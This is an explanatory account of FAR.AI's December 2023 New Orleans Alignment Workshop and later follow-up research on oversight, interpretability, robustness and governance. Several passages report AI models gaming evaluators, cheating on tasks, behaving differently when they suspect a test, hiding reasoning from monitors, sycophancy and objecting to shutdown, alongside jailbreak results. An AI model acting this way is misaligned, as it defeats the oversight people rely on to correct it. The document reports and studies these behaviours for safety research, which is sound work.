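# The New Orleans Alignment Workshop of December 2023

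## How the workshop came about and who took part

The New Orleans Alignment Workshop was an invitation-only meeting on the safety of artificial intelligence. The research nonprofit FAR.AI held it on 10 and 11 December 2023, just before NeurIPS, a major yearly conference on machine learning. About 150 people attended from universities, nonprofits, government and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They heard a keynote by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and more than thirty other talks on how to keep AI systems doing what people want as the systems grow more capable.

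FAR.AI had started only in July 2022. According to its year-end round-up, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it had since grown to 12 full-time staff, produced 13 academic papers and opened a shared office in Berkeley, California, for about 40 people working on AI safety. It also ran workshops, because it thought too few people worked on AI safety for the size of the problem. The New Orleans workshop was meant to help machine-learning researchers learn about recent safety work and find collaborators.

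### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023) split the task into a technical question (how to encode values in a machine) and a normative one (which values to encode). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do at least the kinds of thinking that people typically can.

Most of the talks dealt with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These are neural networks that produce text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zico Kolter (2023) roughly estimates the size of this text at about 10 trillion tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on more specialised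 data, such as examples of following instructions or refusing harmful requests.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to fine-tune models. People rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they rate highly. This works only as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) expected future models to behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably, and several speakers in New Orleans looked for methods that would still work then.

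### From San Francisco to New Orleans

The first Alignment Workshop took place in San Francisco on 27 and 28 February 2023. Researchers from leading AI companies and universities organised it, and 80 people attended, according to FAR.AI's event page, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, opened it with the talk "Confronting the Possibility of AGI". Other speakers discussed how to supervise AI on hard tasks, how misalignment could lead to an AI takeover, and the difficulty of measuring the safety of a model that is aware of its own situation. The two workshops' line-ups overlapped a good deal. Kim, Kolter, Sam Bowman and Roger Grosse all gave short talks in San Francisco and longer ones in New Orleans.

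On the first day in New Orleans, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave (2023), in *AGI Safety*, reviewed what had happened in the nine months between the meetings. He traced the worry about losing control of intelligent machines back to Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, but said it stayed theoretical until about 2016, when leading developers began to set up safety teams. He recalled sensing some hesitation, even in February 2023, around Sutskever's case for taking AGI seriously. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4, and its abilities surprised him.

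In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. Gleave called the declaration a first step. He took it as a sign that governments wanted technical standards, and told the audience that their role was to develop them.

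### Money, people and programme

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, supported the New Orleans workshop with $166,500, or about $1,100 per attendee. FAR.AI hosted the workshop, and Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, helped organise it.

ChengCheng Tan (2024) gives the fullest figures in FAR.AI's own account, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*. Tan counted 149 participants, nearly twice as many as in San Francisco. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, from the University of California, Berkeley, MIT and the Montreal institute Mila, and from nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Tan also mentioned "various government agencies" but named none, so it is hard to judge how large the government presence was.

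The programme had one keynote, 12 presentations and 25 short talks of about five minutes each. Over 500 guests came to an evening social, most of whom cannot have attended the workshop.

Speakers held office hours for longer conversations. Bowman (2023), who gave the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, offered to use his to discuss both his talk and the policies by which AI companies tie their safety measures to their models' abilities. Listeners also asked questions during talks. In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, Gillian Hadfield (2023) had just begun to argue that governments could slow AI down when a listener asked whether her tools would work in China too. Bengio then asked how the national register of AI models that she proposed differed from a licensing system.

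### The opening remarks

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, opened the workshop. According to Tan's summary, he wanted it to bring together different approaches to AI risks and focus on concrete research directions. Tim Lillicrap of Google DeepMind then described his own experiences and urged researchers to treat the matter as urgent and to collaborate with an open mind.

FAR.AI lists no recording of either speech. A little more is known about Lillicrap's because Gleave, who spoke later in the day, replied to it. Lillicrap expected developers to move away from pure imitation of human text and towards self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. He also talked about people losing to AI systems, and Gleave replied that anyone who learned a certain trick could beat a superhuman Go program.

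### Gleave's framework

Gleave's talk presented the scheme around which the organisers had built the workshop. He began with what makes an AI system able to do widespread harm, and distinguished its capability, meaning how much it can do intellectually, from its affordances, meaning what it can act on. He remarked that even Einstein would have been quite limited without a body. A model in a training sandbox can affect very little. It can do more harm when it deals with real users and resources, and more still when it can operate other software or a robot.

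In 2023, developers were already letting models browse the web and run code because it made the models more useful. Nearly everyone on Gleave's team used the coding assistant Copilot, and he had sometimes criticised a colleague's code and then learned that an AI had written it. He thought it was not far-fetched that AI would soon replace a significant part of software engineering, or that a company director would rely on an AI assistant for much of the job.

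He imagined an AI that differed from people only in being 50 times faster, to show how little he needed to assume. He played a video in which people moved so slowly that they looked like statues, which is roughly how humans would appear to such a system. He argued that speed and the ability to make copies would be enough to change the world radically, without any great advance in intelligence.

He then divided the dangers into misuse and rogue AI. Misuse includes recklessness as well as malice, and earlier technologies carried the same danger. Nuclear physics brought both clean energy and weapons, and false alarms have nearly led to the weapons' use. For AI he listed automated hacking, disinformation, mass surveillance and help with weapons of mass destruction, where a model could do work that now requires technical specialists. A rogue AI causes harm by disregarding human instructions, even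 though nobody is trying to misuse it.

One of Gleave's two reasons to take rogue AI seriously was that training can instil tendencies nobody wanted, such as sycophancy. Researchers had found that several language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave a fairly neutral assessment of an argument when asked for one, but praised it if the user professed to love it and attacked it if the user professed to hate it. Developers had often tried to prevent this, and RLHF made some forms of it worse. The finding supports the modest claim that developers do not fully control what a model learns. It does not show that a model would resist its developers, and Gleave said that such tendencies would not cause a catastrophe on their own.

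His other reason was instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals, such as gathering resources, help with almost any final goal. A system that learns by acting in an environment might pick up these goals whatever its task. Alex Turner, who was also at the workshop, had proved that this happens in some simple environments, though the proof does not establish how far it holds for large trained models. Gleave thought that models trained only on text were unlikely to learn very dangerous drives, but he was concerned about the shift to reinforcement learning that he and Lillicrap both expected.

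The two categories of danger share some remedies. Yoshua Bengio (2023) pointed out in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* that an AI nobody can trick or retrain into causing harm is less useful to people with bad intentions, so progress on alignment also reduces misuse.

Gleave also did not think that solving both problems would be enough. Even if AI systems were secure and did what well-meaning designers wanted, if they ran 50 times faster than people, humans would either lose track of an economy run mostly by AI or hold it back to a human pace. He liked neither outcome and admitted that he had no full answer, beyond using AI to help people keep up, for example by having two AIs debate a question too complicated for a human to judge unaided. The worry that humans will lose their place in such an economy is now called gradual disempowerment, and Gleave discussed it in the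 Future of Life Institute's *Can Defense in Depth Work for AI?* (2025).

Gleave proposed four research directions: oversight, robustness, interpretability and governance. Oversight is telling an AI what good behaviour is and judging whether it complies. Good oversight has to ensure that the AI both understands a person's values and has the right intent. In Gleave's example, an AI that sincerely wants to please him might bring him vanilla ice cream because it doesn't know he prefers chocolate. Another might know his preference but threaten to bring vanilla unless he pays it $10.

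Robustness means behaving as intended on unfamiliar or deliberately hostile inputs. Gleave warned against pursuing it alone, because a robust system with the wrong aim will "really reliably do the wrong thing, no matter what you tell it". This is worse than having neither oversight nor robustness, since a fragile system with the wrong aim sometimes breaks down, and people may then notice and step in.

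Gleave also argued for interpretability, which means finding out what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. Developers might need little beyond oversight and robustness on the technical side if they could get both right at the first attempt, but he expected trial and error, and developers who know why a model failed have a better chance of fixing it. His last topic was governance, by which he meant technical safety standards and ways to make sure everybody follows them. A method for building safe AI achieves little if most developers do not know about it or do not care to use it. He answered the objection that a less careful rival will always press ahead by saying that concern about AI safety was international. He cited the International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting with prominent Chinese scientists that FAR.AI had helped to host that autumn.

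The programme followed this scheme closely. FAR.AI's event page, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, lists the same four themes, except that it adds generalization (how a model applies what it has learned to new cases) to robustness.

### The order of the talks

The speakers' passing remarks reveal part of the timetable. Gleave spoke on the first day, since he referred to the time ahead as "today and tomorrow", and he said that Bowman, Kim and Grosse would speak "later today". Owain Evans (2023), in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, said that Grosse had yet to speak. Roger Grosse (2023), in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, mentioned what Evans had said "this morning", so Evans spoke on the first morning. Kim spoke after Bowman, since she took up his point about human biases, but it is unclear whether she spoke before or after Grosse.

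Dawn Song (2023) said in her short talk, *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, that Kolter would speak "tomorrow", so Song spoke on the first day and Kolter on the second. Hadfield also spoke on the second day, since she recalled something Gleave had mentioned "yesterday".

No such remark shows which day Bengio gave his keynote, or which day Collin Burns gave his talk about work at OpenAI, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Hadfield addressed Bengio on the danger of single points of failure, a theme of his keynote. But Bengio had written on the governance of AI before the workshop, so she could have done this without hearing the keynote first.

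The dates on FAR.AI's website are unreliable. Bengio's recording is dated 10 December and all the others 9 December, the day before the workshop opened. Most of the San Francisco recordings are similarly dated 26 February, the day before that meeting began. Moving every New Orleans date forward by a day would not correct them all, because Kolter and Hadfield spoke a day later than other speakers whose recordings have the same date. The year-end round-up is dated 1 December 2023, although it describes the workshop as over.

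The number of talks does not match either. One keynote, 12 presentations and 25 short talks add up to 38, but FAR.AI's event page has 35 recordings. If FAR.AI counted the opening remarks by Ngo and Lillicrap as presentations, those remarks would account for two of the three missing recordings.

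## The keynote and the talks on hidden reasoning, oversight and interpretability

### A safety guarantee that improves with computing power

Many theories can fit the same data, and standard training tends to settle on one of them. In his keynote, Bengio argued that this is dangerous because a system with the wrong theory may be confidently wrong about an action that kills people. He wanted AI to take all the plausible theories into account.

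He gave the example of a robot facing two doors, with two theories that are equally likely given what it has seen. Under one, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, there is cake on the left and nothing of interest on the right. A robot that picks a theory at random and acts on it goes left half the time. The left door is deadly with probability 1/2, so the robot causes deaths with probability 1/4. A robot that takes both theories into account goes right, since neither predicts deaths there.

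Bengio turned this into a rule that the AI refuses an action if the probability of harm, given the situation and all its data, exceeds a set threshold. This probability is a Bayesian posterior, so each theory is weighted by its probability given the data. In the example, the probability of harm is 1/2 for the left door and 0 for the right.

A real system would face an exponentially large number of theories. It can work out the weight of any single theory by multiplying its prior probability by how well it explains the data, but it cannot add up the weights of all of them. Bengio's group had developed generative flow networks to get round this. Call the situation x, a theory y and the theory's weight R(x,y). The network learns a probability π(y|x) of proposing each theory and an estimate S(x) of the total weight. Training pushes them towards the constraint

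π(y|x) · S(x) = R(x,y)

by reducing the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

(log π(y|x) + log S(x) − log R(x,y))²

If the constraint holds for every y, summing both sides over all y gives S(x) on the left, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the total weight on the right. S(x) therefore equals the total weight, even though the network never computes the sum, and the network proposes each theory with its posterior probability, R(x,y)/S(x).

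With two theories of weights 1 and 3, the only solution is S = 4 with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. A network that starts with equal probabilities and S = 2 fits the first theory, since 1/2 × 2 = 1, but not the second. With equal probabilities, no value of S fits both, so training has to change the probabilities too.

A larger network trained for longer should come closer to the true posterior, so Bengio expected safety to improve with more computing power. He contrasted this with reinforcement learning, where a more capable system gets better at finding flaws in its reward. His group had so far applied the method only to fairly small problems, such as working out which variables in a dataset cause which others.

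He acknowledged that the network may miss the correct theory altogether. He therefore proposed making sure that it covers every theory humans have written down, which would guarantee only that no human would have found the action outrageously dangerous. He also acknowledged that averaging can hide a correct warning, because the average risk may look small if only one theory, with a probability of 1%, predicts catastrophe.

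Listeners questioned whether Bengio's method would work. One said that some researchers at MIT doubted that a network trained on certain inference problems could handle new kinds. Bengio replied that neural networks are best at generalizing to new cases, and that a Bayesian system would output "I don't know" when it faced a problem it couldn't handle. Another listener asked how he could be sure that the prior did not rule out the correct theory. He suggested treating theories as computer programs of unlimited length, so that the prior would exclude none. Neither reply is a proof, and the first assumes that the network approximates the posterior well in unfamiliar cases, which is what the first listener had questioned.

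In the political half of the keynote, Bengio said he feared a single point of failure, in which one laboratory had the most powerful AI and misused it or lost control of it, and nobody else could respond. He proposed a network of laboratories in several countries, governed democratically and funded mostly by governments, that would share their work with one another but not with the rest of the world. When a listener asked how to bring in countries that do not value democracy, Bengio suggested a looser second tier, modelled on nuclear agreements, in which countries such as China and Russia would accept mutual oversight without sharing secrets.

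### From the keynote to Scientist AI

Two months later, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* linked to the keynote and addressed the problem of the drowned-out warning. Bengio now proposed that the AI search for any plausible theory that predicts major harm from an action, and refuse the action if it finds one. The serious danger was still that the system would miss a theory, since wrongly including one would only make it too cautious. A network does not generate theories to which it assigns a low probability, so it gets no signal that it has overlooked them.

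In August 2024 Bengio and six co-authors derived mathematical bounds on the probability of harm under the true but unknown theory. He summarised the result and its open problems in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. The experiments agreed with the mathematics, but they covered only toy settings where the posterior can be calculated exactly. Nobody yet knew how to search for a cautious theory fast enough during use, how to avoid rejecting too many harmless actions, or how to stop an AI agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator.

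In the keynote, Bengio called an AI that only proposes theories and never acts a "simple but incomplete solution", because defending against hostile AIs would probably require an agent. By 2025 he had made non-agentic AI the centre of his work. He and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and that could vet the actions of other AIs. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it, and that December he presented *A Safety Argument for the Scientist AI* (2025) in a tutorial at NeurIPS.

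### Reasoning without written steps

Evans spoke about what he called out-of-context reasoning, an ability that could undermine safety tests. In ordinary, in-context reasoning, the prompt contains two premises, "A implies B" and "A", and the model writes out the steps to B. In out-of-context reasoning, the premises appear in separate training documents, the prompt contains only the question, and the model has to answer immediately. It might recall and combine the premises as it answers, or it might have already combined them during training.

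If models were good at this, removing information from their training data would offer little protection. Evans gave the example of GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Even if its developers left every description of a planned safety test out of the training data, the model might infer from the rest what the test would be like and that it was the kind of system being tested. It could then behave well during the test. If models were bad at this, they would have to write out their reasoning to reach new conclusions, and a person or another model could read along and stop them.

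His group had tested this by teaching models about invented chatbots. One training document might state that a company called Latent AI makes the chatbot Pangolin, and another that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked the model to answer a question about the weather as Latent AI's chatbot would. Training on the bare statements failed completely. After training on about 300 GPT-4 rephrasings of each fact, models that needed only one fact did nearly as well as when that fact was in the prompt. When they had to combine two facts, they did far worse, though still better than chance. Larger models did only modestly better.

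In a second experiment, the group found what it called the reversal curse. Models that had learned that the fictitious Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* could identify her when given her name. But when asked who directed the film, they assigned her name no higher a probability than a random one. This held for models from 330 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

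The experiment closest to gaming a test used Llama, Meta's language model. Evans's group trained it on statements that an AI evaluator gives high scores to answers containing a certain trick, then asked it for a film review that would score well. It used the trick 4% of the time, whereas a copy without this training never did. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the trick so heavily that the model soon used it in most reviews. When the prompt said that a human would judge the review, the model never used the trick. So a model can use what it learned about an evaluator from its training data to cheat that evaluator, but here the statements described the trick explicitly and the prompt explained the scoring. Evans called the result very preliminary.

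Models have since improved a good deal. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models including GPT-4o still could not combine two newly taught facts, but could sometimes combine a new fact with one they already knew. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of these two-step questions correctly without writing any reasoning, and 34% of three-step ones. The questions draw on facts that probably appear many times in the models' training data, so they are easier than Evans's invented ones. In a 2026 primer, Evans called Greenblatt's posts a notable update. He still recommended the video of his New Orleans talk as an introduction, but warned that it is "somewhat outdated".

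In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that advanced models were becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. In a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.

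A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discussed figures that Anthropic obtained by examining models' internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice it made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objected that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changes.

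A small experiment suggests an answer for a sister model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when it was told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the same line made almost no difference for its predecessor (57% against 53%). Peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. Since the test was disclosed in the prompt, the result concerns what a model does once it knows it is being tested, and leaves open whether it could have worked this out from its training data.

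### Debate before a human judge

Even when a model does explain itself, people may know too little to judge the explanation. Bowman wanted a way to get trustworthy answers from models to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. In his version of debate, a human judge chooses between two answers, and two AI debaters who know more than the judge are each assigned one to defend. They must back their claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a quotation or a piece of code. In training, a debater's reward depends on how confident the judge is in its answer.

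The judge may also refuse to decide. If one debater argues better but does not fully prove the case, the judge should stay at 50-50. Bowman accepted that many debates would end this way, so long as the judge was right in the rest.

Models were barely good enough for the task in early 2023, so Bowman's group at New York University began with people in every role. Many of them came from the university's debating team. The questions were about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. Debaters had the whole story, while judges saw only the excerpts that debaters quoted. After months of practice, the judges were right about 84% of the time. They were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions, which worried Bowman because the training had been so intensive.

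For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who was also told to defend one answer, right or wrong. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate, and the debate transcripts were 68% as long, because judges with one adviser had to ask many more questions to be sure they hadn't missed anything.

At Anthropic, colleagues had begun to run debates between copies of the language model Claude 2, with another copy as the judge. Each side wrote one long argument. Training improved the debaters by 100 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. By the Elo formula, a trained debater would beat an untrained one about 64% of the time. The judge became more accurate even though the dishonest side was also getting more persuasive. Its accuracy was still not great in absolute terms, and no human judges had taken part.

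Bowman had two main doubts about debate: for some questions, even the simplest correct argument may be too long for any human to follow, and people may have blind spots that no amount of training removes. A listener added that a debater trained to win would learn to hide its errors in those blind spots. Bowman said he would use debate only with a small group of highly trained judges, to verify safety or check other methods, but conceded that if the blind spots were deep, "none of this works". Bengio asked what would happen if both debaters lacked the right theory. Bowman answered that the judge must check every step rather than favour the better performer, which makes reliable debates long and expensive.

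Later experiments supported the basic result but limited its scope. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story questions with AI debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and optimising the debaters for persuasion made judges more accurate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks with weaker models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. These mixed results are a problem for Bowman's aim, because on the hardest scientific questions a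 model's advantage will often be greater skill rather than access to a hidden text.

Bowman's group had built a harder test for such questions, called GPQA. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists with PhD-level training, that experts from other fields mostly get wrong even after half an hour or more of web searching. GPT-4 with search scored 39%, and Bowman concluded that models were not yet good enough to debate the questions. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 outscored PhD-level experts on a difficult subset of them, and by late 2025 the best models scored above 90%. GPQA no longer separates the leading models well, but models now have the advantage over most human judges that Bowman was waiting for.

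### Tracing answers to training data

Grosse looked for the origin of a model's answers in its training data. He presented work from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), released that August. An influence function estimates how the probability of a given answer would change if one training example counted slightly more.

The calculation starts with the gradient of the loss on that example, which measures how the model's error on it changes with each parameter. Multiplying this gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how the total loss curves in every direction, and reversing the sign gives the estimated shift in the parameters. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the answer's log-probability gives the estimated effect on the answer. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so Grosse's team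 had to approximate it. They applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had stopped at hundreds of millions.

The kind of training text that most influenced a model changed with the model's size. For a word problem about selling clips, the most influential text for a model with 800 million parameters merely contained the word "clips" many times, while for the largest model it was a worked solution to a similar problem. The team also took a conversation in which a model objects to being shut down and translated it into Korean and Turkish. English training texts had essentially no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but in the largest they influenced the translations as much as they influenced the English original.

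Influence functions also gave evidence of the reversal curse. Sentences that described an invented country's first president and then gave the name strongly influenced the answer, while sentences in the opposite order helped no more than the name alone. Evans's group confirmed this by training models, which is valuable support for a method that relies on approximations.

Laura Ruis and colleagues later applied the method to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer, while those for mathematical questions tended to show how to solve that type of problem. This suggests that the models had learned procedures and were not just recalling solutions. Grosse has since returned to Evans's subject, out-of-context reasoning, which the research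 training programme MATS lists on its page *Roger Grosse* among the topics of the projects he supervises there.

### Concepts that people lack

Kim thought that interpretability research had gone wrong by assuming that machines think in human concepts. She compared the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, a slow-growing attachment somewhere between liking and love, to people who have no word for it. Machines have even less in common with people than people have with each other, and she expected both their best ideas and their most surprising failures to come from concepts that people do not have.

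As evidence, she criticised popular tools, including some of her own, for highlighting the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. In 2018 she and her colleagues had replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones. This made the network's decisions meaningless, but the highlighted images looked almost the same. On stage she swapped the two sets of images and told the audience that they had not noticed.

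She proposed that people learn the machine's concepts instead, and tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself superhuman chess without seeing human games. Her team searched its internal states for patterns that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in those it rejected. They kept only patterns they could teach to another AI and that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did. Grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, saw AlphaZero's moves with no further explanation, and tried new positions.

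All the players improved, though none learned every concept. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for less valuable pieces and a lasting advantage in position, which human players rarely do without an immediate gain. Kim compared the players only with their own earlier attempts, so practice may explain part of the improvement. It is also far easier in chess than in most fields to check whether a machine's unfamiliar idea is good, because chess has a clear winner.

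Kim later moved from chess to language models. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), she, John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos trained new words into a model for concepts that people wanted to control. One word let users set the length of an answer, and another produced more varied answers. People already have both concepts, so the experiment tested communication from people to machines, and not yet the harder direction, from machines to people, that she had tried with the grandmasters.

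## The talks on robustness, generalization and governance

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Kim's chess experiments suggested that a program can find good ideas that people lack. Gleave used the board game Go to show that a program can play far better than any person and still miss a danger that amateurs easily learn to see.

Gleave had looked for the kind of AI system most likely to be reliable and chose Go programs. By his figures, AlphaZero won 99.97% of its games against the program that first beat top professionals, and KataGo, a newer open-source program, beats AlphaZero about 98% of the time. A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Gleave showed a game in which KataGo's stones were closing a ring around some of his colleague Kellin Pelrine's stones, while Pelrine slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo missed several chances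 to save its stones and lost the whole group.

KataGo chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. More search makes the trick harder but does not prevent it. An automated opponent that Gleave and his collaborators had trained to find weaknesses still won 72% of its games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Gleave said nobody would search more than 10,000 against a human. One of the researchers behind *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) also learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Winning almost every ordinary game is therefore weak evidence that a program can cope with an opponent who looks for its mistakes.

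KataGo's developer had been training the program on the attack since December 2022, and the improved versions defended well against the original opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new opponents against these versions. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added its positions to the training data, but another new opponent won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching about a thousand times as many positions as it needs to play at a superhuman level.

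The team also tried an arms race, in which attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly every attack it had trained on. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games against that defender at a moderate level of search. Using a different type of neural network from KataGo's did not help either. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same encirclement, and people find all the variations about equally easy to stop.

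The defences made attacks harder, particularly against a program that searched deeply. But Go should have been an easy case, since it has few legal moves and the weakness was already known. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, now that the network type has been ruled out as the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never lose games over a blind spot they share. If they are right, the problem may spread, since Lillicrap had told the workshop to expect more self-play in AI generally.

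### Testing language models against attackers

Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, reported a similar gap between ability and reliability in language models. Her group's DecodingTrust project tested models from eight perspectives, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness, both in ordinary use and under attack. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in ordinary use but was sometimes more vulnerable under attack. Song suggested that this was because GPT-4 is better at following instructions, including those from an attacker.

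She also warned that attacks developed on openly available models often work on closed ones, and that fine-tuning on very few hostile examples can completely undo a model's safety training. She said that researchers had made tremendous progress on attacks but very little on defences, and that no effective general defence existed. The next day Kolter demonstrated the problem live. According to Tan, he got GPT-3.5 to answer the kind of request it is trained to refuse.

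The best safeguards have since become much stronger. In July 2026 FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of four leading models. FAR.AI had sent the models several hundred thousand prompts built from known attack techniques, to see whether they would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It looked for "universal jailbreaks", reusable methods that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding one.

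| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyber attacks alone |

These figures assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools. Experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. FAR.AI attributes the stronger results to more than a year of investment in several layers of defence, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and argues that developers with weaker results could copy these defences. The stronger results are good evidence that the defences work against known attacks, but they are less reassuring about new ones, because KataGo's defences also held until somebody trained a new attacker.

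### A weak teacher and a strong student

Collin Burns asked what happens when the people supervising an AI know less than it does. OpenAI had formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on this problem, and Burns previewed the team's first paper a few days before its release.

RLHF may fail once people can no longer judge a model's work, for example when it writes a program too complicated for anyone to tell whether it is safe to run. Nobody could test this directly in 2023, because no superhuman model existed. Burns proposed an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model stands in for the superhuman AI. He would consider it a huge milestone if a GPT-2-level model could align GPT-4 as well as people do.

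The experiment compares three trainings on the same task:

- **The weak supervisor:** the small model learns from correct labels. In Burns's first example it reached a little over 60% accuracy.
- **The strong ceiling:** the large model learns from correct labels, which gives an estimate of the best it can do.
- **The strong student:** the large model learns only from the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.

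Burns thought the student might learn its teacher's mistakes, because training rewards it for copying the teacher. But pretraining may already have made a large model able to do the task, in which case poor labels might be enough to specify what people want. Across 22 language tasks on subjects such as ethics and common sense, students usually did better than their teachers but worse than the ceiling.

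The paper measures this with the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If, for example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 20 of a possible 30 points and so recovered two thirds of the gap. A share of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a share of 1 means the poor labels did not lower its score.

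Burns's team then added a term to the loss (the quantity that training reduces) to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's label. In the paper, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. The talk described a teacher with about 60% accuracy producing a student with over 80%. The change helped on about three quarters of the language tasks, but did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small.

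Results were much weaker for reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of several answers people will prefer. RLHF depends on such models, so this is the task closest to real alignment work. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns said strong results on the tasks that matter most for alignment were "still a totally open problem".

Some listeners doubted the comparison. One asked whether the large model would do better if the researchers ignored the weak labels. Burns conceded that for the largest models, a well-written prompt was competitive with his method, though he expected prompting to break down in future. The paper gives two more reasons why the experiment may be too easy. Its models were pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. A future model will also probably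 be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, so it may be more likely to imitate its teachers than GPT-4 was to imitate a small model.

Another listener pointed out that the researchers knew the student had improved because they had the correct answers, and asked how anyone would know that a model had generalized as intended if people could supply only flawed labels. Burns suggested checking whether the training data allows several generalizations that make very different predictions. If it does, he said, nobody should trust the result. He added that this was mostly future work.

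The paper's own results strengthen the objection. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

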